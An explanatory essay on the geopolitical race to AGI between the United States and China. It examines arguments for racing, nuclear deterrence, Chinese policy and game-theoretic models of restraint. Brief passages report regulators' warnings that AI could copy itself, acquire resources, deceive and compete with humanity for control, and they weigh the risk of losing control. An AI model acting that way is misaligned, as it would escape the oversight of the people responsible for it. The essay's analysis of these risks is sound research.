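# The race to AGI and how it pressures rivals to respond

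## The race to AGI and the argument for winning it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The leading American AI companies are trying to build AGI and expect ASI to follow, and Chinese companies are competing with them. Many people in American politics and industry describe this as a race between nations, in which the first to reach AGI wins permanently.

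AGI could lead to superintelligence by automating AI research. Once AI systems can do the work of the engineers who build them, developers could use many copies to design better systems, which would then design even better ones. Researchers call a fast version of this loop an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the coding agents AI labs now use are arguably an early stage of this process. If the loop is slow, states and societies will have time to adapt.

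The United States is usually described as the leader, meaning the actor ahead in AI capability, and China as the chief follower. A follower is any actor behind the leader that could still respond. Both terms also apply to companies. AI laboratories wanted Washington's help with a slowdown in July 2026 because, according to experts cited in Fortune (2026), a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

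A decisive advantage is a lead that lets its holder overpower or dictate to every rival, including nuclear powers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. His definition, which appears in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, requires "complete world domination". Advocates of racing tend to use softer phrases, such as "robust military superiority", but military superiority can fall short of a decisive advantage. The United States, for example, has long had stronger conventional forces than Russia without being able to dictate to it.

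Finally, in a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Suppose the United States builds a vast data centre because it fears what China may build. Officials in Beijing see it and now have the same reason to build their own. Both governments can end up closer to a fight even if neither wants one.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Reduced to its steps, the case that he and others make runs as follows:

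1. Superintelligence is near.
2. The first state to have it will gain a decisive advantage over the rest.
3. A rival will pursue it regardless of what the leader does.
4. So the leader must get there first.

Strictly, the conclusion also requires the premise that living under the rival's decisive advantage would be intolerable. Proponents do include this premise, and much of the argument's persuasive force comes from it.

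Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made the most specific claims about timing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he appealed to scaling laws, the regular pattern by which models grow more capable as developers use more computing power on them. If the pattern held for another year or two, he wrote, the likely result was "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he reported that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Earlier expert estimates were more cautious. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though the estimated dates have quickly moved closer since then and many people now expect AGI within a decade. The case for racing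 requires only that AGI is close enough for what governments do now to affect who gets there first, not that it arrives by the earliest of these dates.

The premise of a decisive advantage requires stronger assumptions. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in and at least as numerous as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be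 enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

Amodei makes a similar comparison with different armies. He imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses and assigns ten million to military strategy, ten million to drone manufacture, ten million to weapons research and so on. He concludes that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. Both comparisons use historical armies separated by decades or centuries of technology. They illustrate the claim that AI would turn a lead of a few years into a gap that large, but they don't support it.

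Nuclear weapons raise a further difficulty, since a country with a secure arsenal can deter even a much stronger enemy. Aschenbrenner expects new technology to overcome this deterrent, with better sensors finding the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones sabotaging nuclear forces on the ground, and robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which opposes racing, sets out two conditions for him to be right, both of which critics doubt. Superintelligence must bring a very rapid leap in military capability, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement, and it must undermine nuclear deterrence.

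In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged the best Chinese models to be comparable at most to those of second-tier American laboratories, but he predicted an extraordinary effort once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". In January 2026 Amodei argued from incentives in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and that he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop.

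The argument depends heavily on the word "regardless". If Chinese leaders would hurry only because Americans are hurrying, then racing helps create the rival that is supposed to justify it. This is a security dilemma, and the essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for not discussing it. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

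Aschenbrenner warns that losing the race could mean a dictator with a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force. Such a ruler would have no coups or revolts to fear, so the regime might never end. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese government's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone, but he thinks its record makes this a terrible bet. Amodei also fears that AI could make repression permanent. One can share their distrust of Beijing and still see that a Chinese official who expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage, and found that intolerable, could make the same argument for China winning.

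### Who holds it, and in what form

Amodei's version has changed more than once. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and so reach what he called an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union's collapse left the United States without an equal. The coalition would also share AI's benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support. Katzke and Futerman quote both phrases and observe that they give China and Russia clear reason to worry.

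By June 2026 Amodei had described how the coalition would work. Members would share advanced chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another with AI and against it, and they would have to renounce AI-powered repression at home. Any country that met the standards could join, ideally including the whole world eventually. Anthropic takes the same position in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and that their present task is largely to avoid squandering their advantage.

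Then in September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He laid out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. As The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his condition was that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. So one can accept most of the premises and still reject developing AI as fast as possible. A leader that is far enough ahead can slow down somewhat and stay ahead. Aschenbrenner himself wanted a lead of about two years partly so that the United States could use some of it for safety.

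A body that advises Congress took up the argument in November 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that lawmakers set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and obtain it. The name refers to the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. A month later Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea was gaining influence but had so far had little effect on policy. The dominant view was still that the United States should keep a general technological lead over China.

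That remained a fair description of the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration published in July 2025. In its foreword Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Much of the plan concerned energy, deregulation, data centres and chip factories, and as TIME noted in *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025), it did not mention AGI. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House, told the magazine that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion unlikely. These officials badly wanted to beat China, but they did not hold the premises that would make coming second a permanent defeat.

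Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on his social network in a post that The Straits Times, in *Five ways the US and China clash over AI*, dates to 13 September 2026. In it, he dismissed Amodei's call for caution and described opposition to data centres as a conspiracy that pleased only China. Nothing in the full text, which Republic World printed under the headline *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*, indicates what winning would consist of. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, compares Trump with Amodei and finds that both want to keep the American lead but differ over how fast to go. Kumari is right about this, but the two men may have different races in mind.

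### Three contests under one name

People use "the AI race" for at least three things. One is the commercial competition to sell the most chips, models, cloud services and robots. The runner-up in a market can still do well, and the order can change. Aschenbrenner recalls that OpenAI seemed far ahead of Google in late 2022, but that Google was competing seriously a year and a half later. According to The Straits Times, American firms have made many of the biggest advances in humanoid robots, while Chinese firms are pushing ahead in commercial use. Most of the 2025 Action Plan is about this kind of competition.

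Another is competition over military uses of AI, in drones, intelligence and cyberattack. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to keep them from the People's Liberation Army, and The Straits Times reports that at least seven university laboratories supporting China's armed forces have tried to obtain Nvidia's advanced chips. A country that falls behind here can lose lives and territory. But falling behind need not be final, as Aschenbrenner himself says. A country that trails in stealth or hypersonic missiles can make up for it with strengths in other areas.

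The contest for superintelligence is the only one of the three that proponents can plausibly call winner-take-all, meaning that the first to finish gets a decisive advantage and the rest get little or nothing. Katzke and Futerman stress that a state can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. If AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states can probably maintain rough military parity.

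Speakers move from one contest to another without saying so. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed comparably to some of OpenAI's best and, by DeepSeek's own figures, cost far less. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, cited it to the White House as proof of a narrowing lead and, TIME reports, as a reason to cut regulation. The model was good evidence of strong Chinese competition in AI products, but it did not show that the Chinese state was making a bid for superintelligence. OpenAI stood to gain from lighter regulation whether or not China was making such a bid.

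The confusion comes partly from rhetoric, but also from the fact that all three contests draw on the same chips, data centres and researchers. A foreign government watching a huge American data centre go up cannot easily tell whether it will be used for office software, weapons research or an attempt at superintelligence. A cautious government will plan for the worst of these, which could turn a commercial rivalry into a security dilemma.

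### What a follower can do

If China's leaders come to share Aschenbrenner's view of what winning the race would bring, they can try to catch up by building and spending more. They can copy or steal the front-runner's work, sabotage its projects, or attack them outright. They can also seek an agreement that limits what both sides build, and they can try several of these at once.

All four appear in Aschenbrenner's own chapter. He expects China to try to outbuild the United States in electric power and data centres, and to steal American algorithms or the finished AI itself unless the laboratories tighten their security. He foresees "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. He wants Washington to offer a deal, but only once it is clear that the United States will win, because China will then have no other option. That timing is awkward because a follower has most reason to strike when it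 sees that it is about to lose for good. Aschenbrenner grants that the incentives for a first strike would at first be "tremendous".

Anyone who argues for racing has to account for the whole list, because the premises cover only the value of the prize and the rival's wish to have it. They support trying to get there first only if racing still leaves the leader safer after the follower's best response. A bigger prize gives the leader more reason to race, but it also gives the follower more reason to steal or attack. Katzke and Futerman use this against proponents of racing, arguing that a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals fail to see what superintelligence would mean, cannot detect the project, or think they can win themselves. But the argument for racing assumes that rivals understand the stakes, a project of this size would be very hard to hide, and a rival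 that expects to win must be close behind.

A leader also cannot deal with the responses one at a time, because blocking one may push the follower towards another. A simulation that TIME attended in Paris illustrated this. Former officials, academics and AI researchers played governments in a world racing to AGI. The American team expected China to try to catch up, so it blocked all chip exports there. The moderator told the players that they had just raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. The result is not a forecast, since the game's designers build their own assumptions about AI into its rules and admit that it predicts poorly.

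## Whether coming first would be decisive, and whether China thinks so

Chinese leaders have reason to panic about second place only if they expect it to be permanent. American advocates of racing usually believe that it would be permanent and that Chinese leaders expect it to be. Whether they are right depends on engineering and war for the first claim, and on what officials in Beijing write, fund and fear for the second.

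### How fast AI would have to improve

AI that speeds up research could turn a small lead into a large one without slowing the follower. Suppose a Chinese laboratory runs six months behind an American one. If AI then makes technology advance ten times as fast as before, the Chinese laboratory would still be six months behind, but that gap would represent five years of progress at the old pace.

Many experts take a speed-up of that size seriously. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half the researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down.

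Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison gives a rough test of whether that would be enough. He put Iraq's army 20 to 30 years behind the coalition that routed it. If progress ran at ten times the ordinary pace, a state would need a lead of two to three years to open a gap that wide. With a one-year lead, it would need progress 20 to 30 times as fast as normal, and with a six-month lead, 40 to 60 times. This estimate is crude, because nobody can measure military technology precisely in years, but it suggests that coming first would be decisive only with a long lead or an acceleration well beyond tenfold.

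The actual American lead looks short. Researchers at China's top laboratories say they trail the Americans by months or more, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint (2026) carried. Anthropic released Mythos, a system that detects security flaws automatically, early in 2026, and in August the Chinese company Z.AI said it had matched Mythos. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article for the Communist Party journal Qiushi, Yu (2026) writes that the best models' update cycle has shrunk from months to weeks since 2024, and that leading Chinese teams often catch up on a key technology, or pull ahead, within one or two cycles. Yu heads a state research institute and had reason to encourage party readers, so this is probably the optimistic end of Chinese opinion.

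Self-improving AI wouldn't necessarily lengthen the leader's head start in time. If the follower's own research loop starts six months later and runs at the same speed, the follower stays six months behind. It falls further behind only if its loop runs more slowly, most likely because it has fewer chips, or if the leader uses those six months to interfere. Espionage shortens the lead, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect stolen secrets to make any advantage short-lived.

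In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI may produce ideas faster than organizations can put them to use. Suppose AGI comes up with a brilliant idea for a drone swarm. People must still turn it into factories and production processes, and a military must make thousands of further decisions before it can use the swarm in battle. At each step, different departments have different goals and information. Fearon regards these as hard limits on collective decisions, which a smarter adviser cannot remove. Aschenbrenner would answer that robots will do the building, but the leader would need those robots first, and people would have to build the early ones at something like the ordinary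 pace.

For coming first to be decisive, the leader's AI must give it a technological lead worth decades of progress, and its factories and armed forces must turn that lead into working weapons before the follower catches up or protects itself. Some of the best protections require no advanced AI, so it is especially hard to field the weapons before the follower has those protections in place.

### Defeating a nuclear deterrent

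A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy some of the attacker's cities. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war mainly because a state can use them to devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power, but North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion.

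Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of catastrophe. The side that cares more about the stakes can outbid a side with far better tanks. Even an enormous AI-driven economic boom would not let the richer state escape this bidding. To do that, the state would need to be able to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

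To disarm a country with a well-developed nuclear arsenal, an attacker would have to hit submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. AI could help greatly in finding them by combining readings from vast numbers of sensors. But thousands of pieces of hardware would also have to work as intended, and nobody could test the whole operation against the real target beforehand, so any estimate of the odds of success would have very little evidence behind it. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, goes further and argues that combining the sensor data may be beyond any computer. Such arguments often depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard, so the point about testing seems stronger to me.

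The defender can also add decoys to make the search harder, or move its weapons somewhere new. Fearon notes that if AI made missile submarines detectable in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

Missile defence is similarly difficult. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the number of objects that a defender must track. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a desperate state from smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country in advance, or sending them towards its ports in underwater drones. Russia has already responded to American missile defences in roughly this way, by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself.

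An attacker could use cyber operations to disable the enemy's command network without finding every submarine, but the effect would be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. States already keep much of their nuclear control equipment off outside networks, and could isolate it more strictly. Fearon adds that hacking could even discourage war if both sides were good at it, since a general who suspects intruders in his own systems cannot count on any complicated operation.

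This is a strong argument against saying that the first state to reach superintelligence *will* be able to dictate to the rest, but a weaker one for saying that no state ever could, because countermeasures take time and depend on governments noticing the danger. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces as states deploy them today, and that the rush to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. He also accepts that if only one side mastered cyber operations, its conventional army might be much stronger for a while, though he doesn't know whether that is realistic.

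A more basic objection is that people may be unable to judge what superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh on its godlike powers, and suggest that people speculating about nuclear deterrence may resemble gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon replies that if we assume AI could have any power consistent with physics, racing to build it is not a sensible policy. Nobody could trust even their own government with such an AI, on this view, so the rational course would be to destroy AI work everywhere. That seems right as far as it goes, because appealing to unimaginable powers to show that coming first would be decisive also gives whoever is ahead a reason not to build superintelligence.

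Fearon argues that a follower's survival and most vital interests would be safe, but his argument extends to little else. He allows that early users of AI on the battlefield may be able to seize less vital territory, and he worries about China using better targeting against American forces in a war over Taiwan. Such gains would still fall short of a decisive advantage.

### Whether power comes from invention or from use

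The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that coming first would be decisive, mainly for economic reasons. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that technologies with very general uses, such as electricity, shift power between states as they spread through whole economies. This takes decades, and the country that leads in the newest industry may not gain the most. Germany excelled in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States rose further by spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries, with a broad supply of engineers to run it. Japan later led in important branches of electronics but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

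If AI follows this pattern, a country six months behind in models could come out ahead by putting them to work sooner. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, holds a similar view. Ma (2026), in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*, reports a talk in which Wu described national competition in AI as a marathon with a blurred finish line. Wu expects the winner to be the country that spreads AI most efficiently, whoever makes the breakthrough. He says a lack of trust is holding adoption back. Power companies, banks and government offices want to know how much damage an AI error could do, and who would be responsible, before they rely on the technology.

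Ding's history may be a poor guide if AI can help with its own spread. Earlier technologies spread only as people learned to use them, whereas an AI that does most cognitive work could supply much of the missing engineering skill. It would help less with Wu's problem, because banks would still be cautious about using a more capable AI. The case that coming first would be decisive is therefore strongest if the leader can turn AI directly into weapons without waiting for it to spread through the wider economy, though Fearon thinks this is the longest route.

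### What Beijing appears to want

Chinese policy looks more like Ding's contest than Aschenbrenner's. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 is a national strategy for getting AI into ordinary use. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) summarises its six areas as science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and global cooperation. The details range from farm machinery to care for the elderly. The plan also covers automated research and engineering, which could speed up AI development itself.

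Lu Chuanying, of Tongji University, notes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. In an essay in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Lu contrasts an American path that concentrates money and computing power on ever better models with a Chinese one that treats general AI as infrastructure for the whole economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference partly to constraints on the industry, which, together with Beijing's priorities, have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. China may be promoting adoption because it lacks the chips to compete on the most advanced models.

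President Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The title of the speech (Xi, 2026) refers to building "a just and equitable system" for governing AI worldwide. Xi called for AI to remain always under human control and, Mint reports, urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. The target was evidently America's limits on chip sales. The day before, according to DW, representatives of 29 countries had signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Xi was bidding for influence over the rules, which makes sense if he expects a long competition among many states, but also if China is behind and he wants the United States to ease its restrictions.

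Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, was blunter in an article published on 13 September in a magazine of the national internet regulator. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and wants China to mobilise resources nationwide and rely on itself. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) lists the dangers he sees: deepfakes and bots that stir up unrest, foreign spying, attacks on critical systems, and AI leaders who use national security as a pretext to restrict technology and monopolise standards. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him as warning of a "direct threat" to the country's political and ideological security.

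According to *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* (Dima, 2026), Chen also wrote that American forces' use of AI in the war with Iran had fundamentally changed how states fight, and that the side with better algorithms for finding targets could take the initiative on the battlefield. He expects a stronger rival to do China serious harm, but these fears don't amount to a belief that one country will soon win permanently.

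The clearest official sign that China takes a sudden leap in AI seriously comes from its safety regulators. In the 2025 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, the internet regulator warned that AI might make "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. The 2026 edition adds that AI is increasingly able to carry out tasks for people, act in the physical world and deceive. At least in these passages, the regulators worry that no government will control the result of such a leap, whereas Aschenbrenner, who imagines a similar one, worries about which government will own it.

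Most of the evidence on the other side comes from companies. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told employees in July that the firm would spend two years on AI that can improve itself, an effort it calls the "Touch High Project". He also promised heavy spending on safety. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, notes that both Tang and Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, have recently spoken publicly about AGI. The government has also responded to American AI. According to Mint, Mythos alarmed Beijing, which pushed Chinese companies to match it. When American executives called for a slowdown in September, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the call as "fearmongering" and a Cold War tactic for holding a rival back.

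Official statements may not reflect what leaders privately believe, especially in a state that keeps its strategic planning secret. Lu and his colleagues also write partly for American readers, whom they have reason to reassure. But Rendall and colleagues point out that China does not show the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and a crash programme for superintelligence would probably need both. The public evidence suggests that Chinese leaders are determined to catch up and to stop depending on American technology, and that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. It also suggests that the leadership has not adopted the view that whoever gets there first wins permanently, though this could change quickly.

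### How the story of a race can make itself true

American talk could change it. *When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, studies how American technology companies have used the argument that the country must beat China. It traces the argument through sources such as congressional hearings, newspaper advertisements and industry white papers, and connects it to the policies that those using it wanted. One of the four drew on the paper for an article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

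In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was in trouble over its handling of personal data, warned the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defence contractors also warned about Chinese competition. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive made similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling him that America must win "the AI War".

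Officials have used the argument to support different policies. Under Biden they used it to justify restricting what companies could sell to China, and under Trump it became a reason to free companies from regulation. The policy researcher Samm Sacks, quoted in Transformer, calls it an "open secret" in Washington that one can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the mixing of economic and security goals a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. Rendall and colleagues compare the situation to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

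A history like this is good evidence of who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but much weaker evidence that the lobbying caused the policy, since Congress might have paid for military AI anyway. Some of the fear is also plainly sincere, as Transformer acknowledges. Several of the people behind the Biden administration's chip controls had no AI models to sell and had come to the subject through worries about AI itself. Jason Matheny, for example, had researched risks to human survival at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, paid for work at some of the institutions that shaped the policy. It has also funded OpenAI and is Transformer's main funder.

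A commercial motive also does not make a claim false. China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI, its security minister describes AI as a field of great-power rivalry, and its companies have repeatedly closed the gap with American ones. Fear of a capable and unfriendly competitor is therefore well founded. But the evidence does not support the stronger story that China is already racing for superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, considers that story to be "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

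Talk of an AI race can have real effects even if it is exaggerated. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek's 2025 model. They describe a loop in which officials use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, which other people then cite as proof that a race is on. DeepSeek trained its model on chips that Nvidia had made less capable to comply with American export rules. American officials took the model's success to mean that the export controls had gaps and needed tightening. Chinese state media took it to mean that the blockade had failed and that sanctions only push Chinese firms to innovate.

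Liu and Widder overstate their case when they write that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". DeepSeek's engineers had built a competitive model, whatever anyone wrote about it. The loop they describe works better as an account of how a real commercial and military rivalry could turn into a contest for superintelligence. American leaders say that the winner will dominate, and they restrict chip sales to make sure the United States wins. Chinese leaders see a campaign to keep their country down and spend more on catching up. The Americans then point to that spending as evidence that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues fear that China will start racing because Americans kept insisting that it already was.

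### Why belief is enough

Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, separates the strategic facts from what leaders believe about them. Kreps and colleagues make this distinction central because governments act on their beliefs. Even if Fearon is right that no AI could disarm China, a Chinese general who isn't sure of this will still ask for more warheads, better hiding places and a faster AI programme. Some Chinese scholars share the general's doubt. Qi Haotian writes in the Tsinghua report that AI-assisted reconnaissance makes losing a second-strike capability a real possibility, and that both countries speed up their military investment because each fears falling behind.

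Suppose instead that Aschenbrenner is right about the technology and that Chinese leaders think superintelligence is science fiction. The United States could then race for some time without provoking a desperate response. Rendall and colleagues think such disbelief is likely for now because leaders have no experience of superintelligence. They expect the danger to be greatest if it became clear that a rival's AI was improving itself at explosive speed. A trailing country that had ignored the problem for years might then have only months to act.

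Sarah Kreps, in her own chapter, considers the long uncertain period before AGI more dangerous than its arrival, because rivals can easily misjudge one another. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. But openness would be hard to maintain, since a government that believes the prize is decisive has a strong reason to hide its progress. Its rivals must then guess, and its speeches are among their best evidence. An American president who announces that whoever wins AI wins is also telling Beijing that losing would be decisive.

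## How the size of the prize changes what rivals choose

Suppose leaders in Washington and Beijing both believe that the first state with superintelligence will dominate the other. Each government will probably race if it expects the other to race. It is less obvious whether either would hold back if it expected the other to hold back, and an agreement could last only if both would. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which beliefs lead to racing and which to restraint, but not which of those beliefs a government holds.

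### How much trust restraint requires

Take two states that must each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. Four results are possible for each state, and game theorists give each payoff a letter:

- R is the payoff if both hold back.
- T is the payoff for racing alone.
- P is the payoff if both race.
- S is the payoff for holding back while the other races, and so falling behind.

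Let p be the probability, in one state's eyes, that the other will hold back. On average, restraint is then worth pR + (1 − p)S to that state, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is the better choice when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is what the state gains by matching its rival's restraint instead of exploiting it, multiplied by the chance that the rival holds back. The right side is what the state loses by holding back alone, multiplied by the chance that the rival races.

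If R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, restraint is the better choice when 8p is greater than 1 − p, which means p must be above 1/9, or about 11%. A state could think its rival would very probably race and still do best by holding back, because mutual restraint is worth so much more than any other outcome.

Now suppose that falling behind would threaten the state's survival, and set S to −10. Restraint is the better choice only if 8p > 11(1 − p), which means p must be above 11/19, or about 58%. The state values mutual restraint as much as before, but to hold back it now needs to think its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

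In the final case, T is 12, so winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint. R − T is negative, so no value of p satisfies the rule. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

| What the state believes | R | T | P | S | Trust that restraint requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling behind is bearable | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | above 11% |
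| Falling behind threatens survival | 10 | 2 | 1 | −10 | above 58% |
| Winning alone is also nearly as good as mutual restraint | 10 | 9 | 1 | −10 | above 92% |
| Winning alone is better than mutual restraint | 10 | 12 | 1 | −10 | no amount is enough |

The top three rows are trust dilemmas. Each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. The game has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race. In each, neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. The game is also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

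A decisive advantage would raise T, because the winner could dictate to its rival, and lower S for the same reason. Both changes make restraint harder. A low S cannot create a prisoner's dilemma by itself, though advocates of racing usually stress how terrible it would be to lose. Even with S at −1,000 in the first example, a state that was more than about 99% sure its rival would hold back should do the same. But it is hard to imagine an intelligence service being that sure about a secret programme in another country, so a state in a trust dilemma with very high stakes could race just as reliably as one in a prisoner's dilemma.

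A danger shared by everyone deters racing less than one might expect. In the example with the 58% threshold, if any race, whether one state runs or two, carries a risk of disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 5 points, then T, P and S all fall by 5. The gap between P and S stays the same, so a state that expects its rival to race has as much reason to race as before. Only the gap between R and T grows, which lowers the trust needed from 58% to 46%.

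### Do both sides prefer restraint?

Katzke and Futerman argued in 2024 that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which R is greater than T. They accept that the winner would get a decisive military advantage, but they think the United States and China would both prefer that neither built superintelligence, because a race would bring a high risk of war, of losing control of the AI and of concentrating power at home.

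Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, as first printed, gives each state 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it holds back alone and 0 if it races alone. With those payoffs, holding back would be best whatever the rival did, and trust would not matter. But they write that a state should race if its rival does, so the 2 and the 0 are almost certainly reversed. Swapping them produces the first row of the table above.

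They also write that states need less trust as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, and infer that an agreement could work with checks that are far from perfect. The claim about trust does not hold in general. The gap is 9 points in both of the first two rows of the table, yet the trust needed rises from 11% to 58%. The trust needed also depends on how much a state loses by holding back alone, and the premise of a decisive advantage makes that loss very large.

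In one example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would either escape control or allow China to dominate. If the US government considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, it will accept the 10% risk from its own project to avoid the 20% risk from China's. It would stop only if it were more than 90% confident that China would stop too.

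The example depends on the assumption that Chinese domination would be as bad as a loss of control that could kill everyone. If China's system also had a 10% chance of escaping control, the United States would do better to stop whenever it considered Chinese domination less than about 44% as bad as a loss of control, ignoring any benefits of winning. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who faced a similar choice when colleagues feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton thought slavery under the Nazis would be better than taking that chance. Leaders who agreed with him would need much less trust to hold back.

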